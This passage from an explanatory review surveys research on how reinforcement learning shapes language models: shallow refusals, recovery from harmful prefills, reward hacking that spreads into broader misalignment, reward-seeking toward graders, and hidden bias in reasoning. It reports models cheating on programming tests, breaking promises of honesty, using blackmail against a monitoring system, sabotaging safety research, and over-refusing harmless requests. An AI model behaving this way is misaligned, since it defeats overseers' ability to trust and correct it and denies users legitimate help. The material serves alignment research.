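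The training data may contribute too. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the signal distinguishing preferred responses from rejected ones is often concentrated in the early tokens. Reward models and DPO would then learn mostly from the beginnings of responses, regardless of how the gradient behaves at later tokens.

### Reinforcement learning on sampled responses

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives an account that applies directly to reinforcement learning. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished response, given its first $t$ tokens. This is the counterpart of the expected reward $V_t$. The contribution of position $t$ to the gradient of expected harm is

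$$G_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing. Young calls the point after which this always holds the "harm horizon".

The result also covers cases where the opening doesn't fully decide the outcome. The harm information of a position is the average squared change in expected harm when the model writes the token there. The sum of harm information over all positions equals the total variance of harm, and the gradient at a position is at most proportional to the square root of the harm information there. Suppose a model is equally likely to open with a refusal or an offer to help, and that 1% of responses are harmful after a refusal and 99% after an offer to help. The total variance is 0.25, of which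 the choice of opening accounts for 0.24 and all later positions together account for 0.01.

Unlike the argument about confidence, this one applies even when the model is unsure of its next word. If the model is choosing among ten equally likely phrasings of an apology, entropy is high, but the expected gradient is zero because the choice doesn't affect whether the response is harmful. The gradient is zero only on average, and individual GRPO updates at later positions are still noisy.

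Because positions share weights, training on the opening can also change later predictions. Young proves that, beyond the horizon, such changes are unrelated to harm on text the model itself writes. He also predicts that a trained model will be no more likely than its base to return to a refusal after a harmful start. This prediction doesn't follow from the proof, because a model that nearly always refuses would almost never write such a start. Experiments are needed to find out whether learning from refusals carries over to those contexts.

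### Training recovery later in the response

The direct remedy is to train on responses that start with harmful text and then switch to a refusal. Qi and colleagues did this with SFT. Their method increased the divergence from the pretrained model at later positions and often made refusals more robust.

Training a model to recover from harmful text at the start of a response only partly teaches it to recover later in the response. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested whether they returned to refusing after a harmful passage of 25 to 100 tokens. When the passage came partway through a refusal, the version trained on ordinary refusals went on to produce harmful text in 77% to 86% of cases. The version trained to recover at the start of a response produced harmful text in 18% to 34% of cases.

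The third version inserted harmful passages at 32 random positions in each refusal, found the position after which the model was most likely to continue the harm, and trained the model to recover from there. The rate fell to between 3% and 6%. When the passage was at the start, this version did about as well as the one trained for that case, with rates of 7% to 21% compared with 4% to 21%.

Bach and colleagues penalise tokens that the pretrained model favours more strongly than the safety-trained model does. They report that this reduces successful attacks by 48% to 98% across Llama and Qwen models.

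Young proposes adding a recovery penalty to the objective, applied to text that the model would not normally write. Beyond the harm horizon, the penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a word that begins a recovery. If that word has a probability of 1%, adding 3 to its log-odds raises the probability to 17%. If the penalty fades by 1% per token, the probability at the 200th token is 1.5%. He did not test the objective on a model.

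Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, used reinforcement learning to train models to recover from flawed reasoning. Their method, RECAP, extends DAPO. For about half of the safety-related prompts, another model supplied about the first 500 words of the reasoning, which was unsafe for harmful requests and leaned towards refusing harmless ones. The model being trained continued from there. Its reward depended on its final answer, and only the tokens it wrote itself contributed to the update.

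A GPT-4o judge rated the final answers to 313 harmful requests, and the table gives the percentage it considered safe. Both models had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek R1, and all three further training methods used the same prompts.

| Further training | 8B, own reasoning | 8B, flawed start | 14B, own reasoning | 14B, flawed start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 45.1 | 68.7 | 49.2 |
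| SFT | 73.5 | 57.5 | 85.4 | 59.1 |
| DAPO | 96.8 | 79.2 | 99.0 | 80.5 |
| RECAP | 99.7 | 98.7 | 99.0 | 98.1 |

Ordinary DAPO greatly improved recovery even though its training never supplied a flawed start. This is evidence against a strong reading of Young's prediction, but there are other possible explanations. A reasoning model can change its mind before it answers, so its harm horizon may come much later than a chat model's. DAPO also beat SFT by a wide margin when the models did their own reasoning, so its better recovery may partly reflect more effective training overall.

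Recovery training also needs ordinary examples. When every safety prompt had a flawed start, the 8-billion-parameter model did not learn to begin safe reasoning on its own, and its safety scores were lower than when only some prompts had one. Starting responses with safe reasoning instead worked less well than ordinary DAPO, probably because the model could earn the reward just by continuing. RECAP did not make the models refuse more harmless requests. On one test of this, the 8-billion-parameter model's helpfulness score was 91.9% after RECAP, compared with 78.0% after DAPO and 90.4% before either kind of training.

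### When does a reasoning model settle on refusing?

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, first tested whether the reasoning affects whether a model refuses. They had four open models write up to five reasoning traces for each of 1,946 prompts, then sampled up to five answers from each trace. Answers that shared the same reasoning varied much less than answers to the same prompt overall. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning made the outcome almost certain.

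To find where the outcome is settled, researchers cut the reasoning after each sentence and generated ten continuations. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome was often settled after the first sentence. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores (from 0 to 1) of 0.98 and 0.00. In a Qwen model distilled from the same teacher, the same two sentences led to scores of 1.00 and 0.13. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually as the reasoning went on.

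DeepSeek trained the distilled model by SFT on about 800,000 responses from R1, without reinforcement learning. GPT-OSS-20B was trained by SFT on reasoning about safety policies, then by reinforcement learning with a judge that took safety into account. The contrast is consistent with reinforcement learning making the model deliberate for longer, but the two models also differ in design, size and training data. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would require comparing one model before and after that stage.

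The results also cover only 32 prompts, which Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled from those where different reasoning led to different outcomes but repeated answers to the same reasoning agreed. GPT-OSS-20B refused many other prompts every time, and on those it may have been committed to refusing before it began to reason. A refusal rate estimated from ten continuations can have a standard error of 16 percentage points, so the averages are more reliable than the changes measured within any one response.

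Recognising a dangerous request is also different from refusing it. *What the model knows but does not say*, a 2026 study of medical language models, looked for signs of a safety concern in a model's internal activity. It reports that these signs appeared while the model was still processing the request in 11 of 14 cases that the model later refused, and in none of 20 harmless cases. Signs of refusal appeared mainly as the answer began. When the model complied with an unsafe request, the same signs of concern appeared, but no refusal formed.

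A refusal can also weaken late in the reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) uses a model's internal activity to estimate how likely it is to refuse at each token. In reasoning models with poor safety scores, this estimate drops sharply as the reasoning ends. Better-aligned models show little or no drop, and in some the estimate rises. These signals track refusal but may not cause it, so they don't contradict the finding that the first sentence can determine the outcome.

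### Putting the decision before the reply

Because the beginning of a response has so much influence, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, had the model begin with an explicit decision. A system prompt tells it to write an assessment of the user's intent, then "comply" or "refuse", and then its reply. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on multi-turn conversations. In one version, the reward was based on whether the decision was right for a conversation already known to be harmful or harmless.

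Across five tests, Llama gave safe responses an average of 59.9% of the time originally, 66.3% with the system prompt and 90.4% after training. For Qwen, the figures were 46.1%, 71.8% and 93.4%. After training, both models also refused harmless requests more often. On one test, Llama's rate of these refusals rose from 8.0% with the prompt alone to 20.4%, and Qwen's from 14.8% to 26.4%.

Ma and colleagues report that training changed the model mainly in the assessment and around the decision, and that the two versions converged afterwards. Their KL measurements are weak evidence for this, because the team scored every model on a reply written by the original model, which contained no assessment or decision. The KL curve therefore shows how the models differ on other text at the positions where an assessment would normally be.

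Their more informative experiments replaced the model's assessment with a standard one ending in either "refuse" or "comply", then let the model write the reply. With "refuse", even the untrained models were safe every time. With "comply", the untrained models' safety fell sharply, but the trained models remained far safer than the untrained ones. Training had therefore changed the reply as well as the decision.

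Another run updated Llama only on the tokens up to and including the decision. Its safety held up without direct training on the reply, although it refused somewhat more harmless requests. As with the entropy mask, this shows that updates from those tokens are enough to train the behaviour, but not that the model changed only at those tokens.

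## How can rewarding particular choices change a model's general dispositions?

Reinforcement learning rewards particular responses to particular prompts, but it can change a model's dispositions, its stable tendencies to choose one kind of action across situations. In some experiments, models that learned to cheat on programming tests also behaved worse in unrelated situations. In others, learning to cheat had little effect on behavior outside programming.

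The case that a change at a few tokens can alter a general disposition has three steps:

1. Reinforcement learning strengthens choices that the model already makes at least occasionally, so the result depends on the model's tendencies before training.
2. Each update changes weights that the model uses in every context, so rewarding a choice in one context can change choices in others.
3. A model can therefore differ from its base at only a few tokens on the training prompts and still have acquired a disposition that affects its behaviour widely.

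Experiments support the first two steps, with qualifications. The third step holds in models built to demonstrate it, but it is less clear how often it holds in ordinary training.

### How often the behaviour appears before training

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the first step by rewarding models for writing one exact line from a film. Qwen2-7B wrote the line about 3.5% of the time before training. It made no progress for about 40 steps, then learned the line. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it.

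Those two models differ in size as well as in starting probability, so the researchers also used fine-tuning to raise or lower the line's probability before reinforcement learning. Models learned quickly when the probability had been raised and learned nothing when it was near zero.

At a rate of 0.5%, the line would appear at least once in 8% of groups of 16 responses, compared with 43% at a rate of 3.5%. The smaller model might have learned the line with more samples, so the threshold probably depends on the length of the run.

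What a model can learn also depends on the reward. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for text close to the target, models could learn behaviours that had almost no probability at the start. A model therefore doesn't have to produce the finished behaviour before training, as long as some of its responses come closer than others and earn more reward. For example, a grader that scores persuasiveness on a scale could gradually lead a model to a manipulative style it never used at first.

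Starting probability isn't enough to predict the result either, because some behaviours earn more reward than others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines the two. If a behaviour appears in a share $\pi$ of responses, and those responses have an average advantage of $\bar{A}$, its log-weight rises with each batch by

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta\,\pi\,\bar{A}$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. Suppose responses with the behaviour score $g$ standard deviations higher than the rest. Their average advantage is then $(1-\pi)g$, and the average for the others is $-\pi g$. The log-odds of the behaviour therefore rise by

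$$\Delta L = 2\,\kappa\eta\,\pi(1-\pi)\,g$$

If $g$ stays the same, a behaviour that starts at 1% takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%. The report compares predicted and actual reward gains across 318 training runs. It finds that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helps predict the outcome, but adding the behaviour's reward advantage makes the prediction more accurate.

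### Motives that earn the same reward

A reward can also leave open which disposition a model learns. A model might complete a programming task to help the user or to get a high score, and no one can distinguish these motives by checking the finished program. Geodesic, a research group, explored this case with a toy model that selects among a few motives using a softmax.

At each step, a motive's logit changes in proportion to its probability multiplied by its advantage. If two motives earn the same reward but start at probabilities of 30% and 10%, the logit of the more common one rises three times as much, so its lead grows as long as some worse alternative remains. In the simulations, runs that began with different mixtures of good and bad motives had identical success rates throughout training. They behaved differently only in situations outside the training set, where the bad motive led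 to a different action.

Another simulation gave an honest approach an average reward of 0.8 and a cheat a reward of 1. If the two began equally likely, the model learned to cheat. If the cheat began rare enough, the model first learned the honest approach but eventually switched to the cheat with further training. When each update used only a few samples, runs from the same starting point could also end up with different behaviours, depending on which responses came up early.

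Geodesic presents these results as intuitions about what might happen in language models. A real model's motives may not be separate options that it chooses between, and one response could reflect several of them.

### How an update in one context acts in another

The second step follows from the way training changes weights. Suppose the optimiser rewards token $o$ in context $c$ with advantage $\hat{A}$. For a small step of ordinary gradient ascent with learning rate $\eta$, the log-probability of a token $y$ in some other context $x$ changes by about

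$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x) \approx \eta\,\hat{A}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(o \mid c)$$

The dot product is positive when the same changes to the weights make both tokens more likely. If the two tokens depend on unrelated directions in the weights, it is zero, and rewarding one token doesn't affect the other. Shared weights therefore allow a reward for one token to affect others, but they don't determine how far the effect spreads or in which direction.

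Kim and Choi (2026) tested an extreme case of this in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. A small model wrote lists of invented words or numbers and was trained with GRPO on scores from a judge. The judge was another copy of the same model, either prompted or fine-tuned to express love for a particular animal, such as elephants. Each list's score was the probability the judge assigned to it. The small model was trained only on its own lists, which could not contain the animal's name.

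The researchers then compared each trained model with one whose judge preferred a different animal. After 80 steps, they measured how much more likely each model was to name the first animal than the second. They tested 48 combinations of model, judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two for technical reasons. In 17 of the remaining 46, the model's preference clearly moved towards the judge's animal. In six of those 17, the lists contained only numbers.

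Kim and Choi describe the mechanism with a version of the same dot product. To first order, one step changes the preference by a sum over the model's lists, in which each list contributes its advantage times its overlap with the preference:

$$\Delta B \propto \sum_c \hat{A}_c\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(c)\cdot\nabla_\theta B$$

Here $B$ is the log of the ratio between the model's probability of naming one animal and its probability of naming the other. The preference moves if the judge happens to favour lists whose gradients push the model towards the judge's animal. In two of the combinations, the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges. The preference then stopped moving, even though the weights changed as much as before.

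These effects are small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two names by about 7%, and the animal a model named rarely changed. Transfer also seems to occur only when the judge is built from the same model. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any single combination when the judge came from another model family or was larger.

They repeated the experiment with judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, again scoring only meaningless lists. Of 12 combinations, seven showed a clear shift at some point in training. Six still showed one at the end, but two of those six had shifted away from the judge's preference. In four of the seven, the model's answers shifted too. This is good evidence that rewarding one kind of text can change a model's dispositions on another, even when the two have no visible connection. It also shows that the direction of the change can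 be hard to predict.

### One word that selects a whole pattern of behaviour

The third step is easiest to see in a model designed to show it. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. Each question began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, while Bob did the reverse. Every response began with the character's name, and after fine-tuning the model chose each name about half the time.

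Reinforcement learning on 480 questions with label A, which rewarded only correct answers, then taught the model to open with "I am Alice" almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on the same questions under label B fell from 40% to zero. Training on label B instead made the model choose Bob and refuse questions with label A.

The model could still have answered the questions under label B as Bob, but it no longer chose that name, so the main change on the training prompts was at the name. Going from an even choice between two names to near-certainty about one gives a JS divergence of about 0.22 nats. Comparing the two models on these prompts would show a change at one word and little sign that the model had stopped answering under the other label.

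The result also held when the characters had no names and differed only in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese. In another version, the labels were years. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model on those tasks but not on tasks from 2026 or 2027. After further training on 2026 tasks, it still performed badly on 2027 tasks.

These experiments show that a small change in a model's behaviour on the training prompts can accompany a large change on other prompts. They don't show how common this is, because the researchers taught the model both patterns of behaviour and tied each to a single choice. An ordinary model's dispositions may not be tied so closely to particular words.

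### When cheating on tests leads to wider misbehaviour

Reward hacking is a more natural test. A model hacks its reward when it scores well in a way its developers did not intend, such as ending a program before the tests can run. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models became more broadly misaligned after learning to hack rewards in programming exercises. The models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research.

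In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The system prompt hinted at ways to cheat. The model could cheat by stopping the program early or by writing code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so nearly every time after 24 GRPO steps.

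The researchers scored misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1 by averaging ten measures. Eight came from conversations that an AI auditor designed to provoke bad behaviour. The other two placed the model in a company where it could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, reaching 0.25 to 0.36 in the five final models. There was no such rise in runs where the models never learned to cheat.

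Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, prevented most of this misalignment. The models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had not. This matters for the few-token picture because training rewards much the same code with or without the instruction. If the same rewarded actions can lead to different dispositions, we can't tell from a list of reinforced tokens which disposition the model acquired. An outside replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the technique on the models they tested, so its effect may depend on the model or the set-up.

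Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same message before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended it in debates. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, higher than without the documents. The researchers suggest that the documents failed to break an existing association between cheating and misbehaviour, and may have strengthened it.

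### When the effect stays narrow

Other experiments find much less spread. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, first trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to follow a short constitution, a written set of rules for its conduct that included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking these rules.

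One kind of training rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalized it for answering the ordinary versions. Without the constitution training, the rate of harmful answers to new requests in mathematical form rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. With the constitution training, the rate was 60% at step 60 and matched the rate without it by step 120.

The new behaviour spread only partly. Harmful answers also became somewhat more common for requests rewritten as code, but hardly changed for requests written as stories or introduced with "Hypothetically". The penalty for answering ordinary requests probably helped keep the behaviour narrow, because it encouraged the model to distinguish them from the mathematical ones.

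The model's reasoning suggests that reinforcement learning changed how it applied its rules without erasing them. In 92% of the harmful answers from models with constitution training, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not cover the request. In one case, it described an improvised knife as "just a small weapon". After the same reinforcement learning, the original model's reasoning included such an argument in only 34% of its harmful answers. However, a version whose constitution left out the rule against harm took about as long to start giving harmful answers, so the rule itself doesn't explain why constitution training slowed the change.

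The other kind of training used programming tasks that the model could pass by cheating. The original model's rate of cheating on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Models with constitution training also learned to cheat on such tasks. But on short written tasks unlike the training exercises, they still cheated about half as often as the original model. Both kinds of training made harmful actions somewhat more common in simulated office work. Severe misalignment that spreads to unrelated questions stayed near zero.

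Several differences could explain why Khursheed and colleagues saw less spread than Jose and Stastny. The studies used different models and tests of misalignment, and Jose and Stastny told the model how to cheat. Khursheed and colleagues also trained one small set of added weights instead of the whole model, but Jose and Stastny did the same in their document training, so this alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The safest reading is that learned cheating can cause broad misalignment but doesn't always.

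Rewarding good behaviour in some situations can also improve behaviour in others. OpenAI's Jagadeesh and colleagues reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved results on a range of alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced this on GPT-OSS-20B with 100 steps of GRPO (*Beneficial Trait RL*, 2026). The trained model did better in subject areas left out of training and was more resistant to prompts asking it to play a harmful character. The effect was much weaker on other models, perhaps because newer models had less room to improve or needed better training data.

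### Learning to please the grader

A model could behave well throughout training because it is disposed to help, or because it is disposed to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Researchers call the second disposition reward-seeking. Meinke (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A model can exploit a loophole without any concept of a grader, and a reward-seeking model may avoid a loophole because it predicts that the grader would detect it.

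In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two motives. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. If the model writes whichever style it believes the grader prefers, it is seeking reward.

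They measure this with a difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta_f = \mathrm{logit}\,R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R$ is how often the model shows feature $f$. In the first term, the grader $G$ prefers the feature and the other party $D$ opposes it. In the second, $D$ prefers it and $G$ opposes it. A positive value means the model's behavior matches the grader's preference more than the other party's. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a particular party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, and the method correctly identified that party.

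They then applied it to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and EU law, the results changed little during training. The shift toward the grader is therefore unlikely to come from later checkpoints responding more strongly to documents in general.

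In another test, the model promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete a task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards completion (%) | Believes grader rewards honesty (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and 68 at the late one. The early checkpoint broke its promise far less often after either set of documents than before, perhaps because both sets made honesty more prominent. This drop makes the absolute rates hard to compare between checkpoints, but it doesn't explain why the belief had a much larger effect at the late checkpoint.

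Someone reading the model's reasoning would have missed most of this change. On the researchers' tests for reward-seeking, the two checkpoints discussed graders in similar shares of their transcripts (30% to 32%), but the model's beliefs came to affect its actions more.

Training a model to hack its rewards had a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original GPT-OSS-120B and 86 points in the version trained this way. However, reward-seeking may not grow in every run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to reproduce the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and found no effect. Although this was a course project, it is a reason to be careful about generalising from one company's training run.

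### Why varied training might favour general strategies

Reward-seeking could have an advantage that grows as training becomes more varied. The toy model in the post *Physics of RL* divides responses into those that reason about the reward and those that rely on task-specific skills. Each kind becomes more common if it scores better, and the language model gets better at whichever kind it uses more. Progress in one environment partly carries over to similar ones.

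Suppose a run has 100 environments with equal numbers of samples. A trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced on only 1% of the samples. If the skill of working out what the grader rewards carries over between environments, it can be reinforced on all of them. This general strategy could therefore become dominant even if it starts out rare. In the simulations, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to dominate, and the relationship is roughly linear on a log-log plot.

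This result holds only if reasoning about the reward improves scores on average and carries over between environments at least as well as task-specific skills do. It also depends on the unrealistic assumption that getting better at a task one way doesn't help with doing it the other way. A language model that understands a problem can use that knowledge whatever its motive. One reader of the post noted that arithmetic also works in many environments without being reward-seeking. Varied training might therefore mostly strengthen useful general skills.

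*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a more formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and training pipelines. Such measurements could help test the hypothesis from the toy model that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The o3 results are consistent with that hypothesis but don't test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one run instead of runs with different amounts of variety.

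A general strategy can spread during training without changing many tokens. A model might decide in a single sentence to consider what the grader wants, and then solve the task much as before. But a disposition could also affect a response through many small changes, and the evidence on biased reasoning supports this second possibility.

### Biases that build up over many sentences

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how a hidden influence affects a model's reasoning. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions, with or without a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They chose 40 questions where the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points, and for each picked a response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

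To find where the hint had its effect, researchers removed it from the prompt, kept the first part of the reasoning, and generated 100 continuations from that point. They repeated this after every sentence. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually from sentence to sentence, rather than jumping at one decisive sentence. The model without the hint rarely noticed anything wrong with the reasoning it was continuing. The hint also made the model write "Wait" 30% less often, so part of the bias came from reconsidering less often.

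The curves had to rise because the researchers selected responses that ended with the hinted answer, but the gradualness of the rise is informative. If the share of hinted answers climbs from 20% to 60% over 40 sentences, it rises by an average of only one percentage point per sentence. A search for sudden changes, such as the one Ko and colleagues used to find cliffs, could miss all of these small increases.

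A second experiment looked at bias in hiring. Qwen3-8B read a résumé and decided whether to offer an interview. The researchers changed only the candidate's name, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They used eight résumés on which the model's decisions varied and generated 500 responses for each résumé and name. They then grouped similar sentences and resampled from each sentence to estimate how much that sentence changed the chance of an interview.

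The model tended to write different kinds of sentence about different candidates. In a comparison of Black women with White men, sentences that appeared more often for one group also tended to favour that group's outcome, with a correlation of 0.25. In a separate analysis, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the effect of the candidate's name on the decision. That figure may be too high, because the analysis did not use resampling and could have counted sentences that only stated a decision the model had already reached. Still, both results suggest that the name influenced the decision through what the model mentioned, such as whether the candidate seemed overqualified.

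Neither experiment compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, and the hint and the names were in the prompt. But a disposition acquired in training could bias a model's reasoning in the same way. It might make the model slightly more likely to recall a favourable fact, or slightly less likely to check a convenient conclusion.

Token comparisons could easily miss this kind of disposition. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats at each of 1,000 positions adds up to 10 nats, the same total as 0.5 nats at each of 20 positions, but none of the 1,000 would reach the threshold that *Sparse but Critical* uses to count a position as changed.

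The evidence that a few tokens carry most of the effect of reinforcement learning comes from mathematics, and extending it to a model's values is an inference. Refusals in chat models fit this pattern better than honesty, bias and reward-seeking do, because safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens. For the other three, the experiments measure a model's final behavior or how its sentences affect the outcome. Researchers could test the inference on a model that became more reward-seeking during training, using cross-sampling to restore the base model's choices at the most changed positions. If the model still sided with the grader, the disposition would have to be in the many small changes that remained.

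## Where inside the network does the change sit?

Reinforcement learning noticeably changes a model's next-token distribution at only a minority of positions, but it changes weights in every layer. The internal change still looks concentrated in other ways. One direction in each weight matrix's update accounts for most of the improvement in mathematics, and only a few internal features become much stronger or weaker. In the most detailed study of these features, the majority control layout. Researchers have only begun to look for the features behind a change in a model's values.

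### Why few changed tokens don't mean a small internal change

A language model represents each position in the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Each layer in turn adds to these numbers, and their final values determine the logits. The activations differ from one position to the next, but the weights that compute them are the same at every position.

Suppose training adds 2 to one token's logit at every position in a response. At a position where the token had a probability of 30% and one other token had the rest, its probability rises to 76%. The JS divergence there is 0.11 nats, just above the threshold that *Sparse but Critical* uses. At a position where the token had a probability of 0.01%, its probability rises to 0.07%, which is too small a change for a comparison of outputs to flag. The internal change is the same at both positions, so a count of changed tokens shows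 where training affected a close choice, but not how much of the network was involved.

### Most weights barely move

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of published models before and after training. They counted a weight as changed if it differed by more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO and similar methods, changed 4% to 32% of weights, while SFT changed 85% to 94%. The weights changed by reinforcement learning were spread almost evenly over the layers.

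A follow-up experiment repeated the training with every weight frozen except those the full run had changed. With PRIME, a method that also rewards intermediate steps, 90.5% of the resulting weights matched those of the full run, and the model scored 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 69.8% for the full run. Most of that match is automatic, because the full run hadn't changed the frozen weights either. The accuracy is better evidence that the rest of the network didn't need to change.

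Updates were also sparse when a model learned to imitate its own correct answers, which suggests that the sparsity comes more from the text the model trains on than from the reward. The token-level studies of SFT did not include this comparison.

Rounding exaggerates the sparsity, because the "small subnetwork" is only the set of weights that have so far moved far enough for their stored values to change. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values in this format are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of 0.00001 is rounded away. Near 0.0005, they are about 0.000004 apart, so the same change is kept. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test that allows for rounding and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for SFT. When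 they raised the learning rate, so that more changes were large enough to store, most of the sparsity disappeared. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the unchanged share also falls gradually as PPO training continues.

Training runs that start from the same model tend to change many of the same weights, even with different data and algorithms. Zhu and colleagues compared five such runs. In a middle layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance.

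Their explanation starts from the small change in behaviour that each update makes. If the KL divergence between the old and new policies is at most $K$, and any movement of the weights has at least a certain effect on the output, measured by $\mu$, then the size of the step satisfies approximately

$$\lVert \Delta \rVert \le \sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

Changing a weight matrix along the directions in which it acts most strongly would alter the output a great deal and use up the limited change allowed, so updates tend to go in other directions. In an experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training only the half of the weights most aligned with the strong directions worked worst. Training the other half, plus the smallest weights in the aligned half, closely followed ordinary training while updating about 70% of the model.

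Zhu and colleagues also rotated the weights of two layers without changing what the model computes, and the overlap between runs in those layers fell to chance level. This links the pattern to the pretrained weights, although rotation also moves information to different entries of the matrix, so some loss of overlap was inevitable. They found the same avoidance of strong directions in agents and preference-trained models, so it isn't limited to mathematics.

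### One dominant direction in each matrix

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, studied the shape of the update. Subtracting a weight matrix's original values from its trained ones gives $\Delta W$, which singular value decomposition writes as a sum:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\mathsf T}$$

Each term measures how far the incoming activations point along $v_i$, multiplies the result by $\sigma_i$, and adds that amount along $u_i$. Cai and colleagues kept only the term with the largest $\sigma_i$ in each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the whole update, and added it to the base model. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this replaces 16.8 million numbers with about 8,200.

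The resulting models were on average 99% as accurate as the fully trained models on reasoning tests. Cai and colleagues describe this as recovering over 99% of the gain, but their measure is the ratio of the two models' accuracies. If the base model scores 60%, the fully trained model 80% and the reduced model 79.2%, the ratio is 99%, but the reduced model has recovered 96% of the gain, which is still most of it. Models trained by SFT or distillation needed many more terms, and their updates were ten to a hundred times larger.

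The finding is compatible with that of Mukherjee and colleagues, who measured the rank of similar updates at over 99% of the maximum, because rank counts every nonzero term, however small. If the largest $\sigma$ is 10 and 999 others are 0.1, the rank is 1,000, yet the largest term holds 91% of the update's squared size. The finding is also compatible with that of Zhu and colleagues, because the directions that training avoids are those of the original weights, not those of the update.

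The dominant direction also develops steadily. Cai and colleagues extrapolated it from early checkpoints and reached more than 96% of the final performance up to 2.5 times faster. But "rank 1" describes the change to each matrix separately. A model with 36 layers and seven matrices in each would have 252 such directions, so even a rank-1 change is spread across the whole network.

### The update turns when a model learns to cheat

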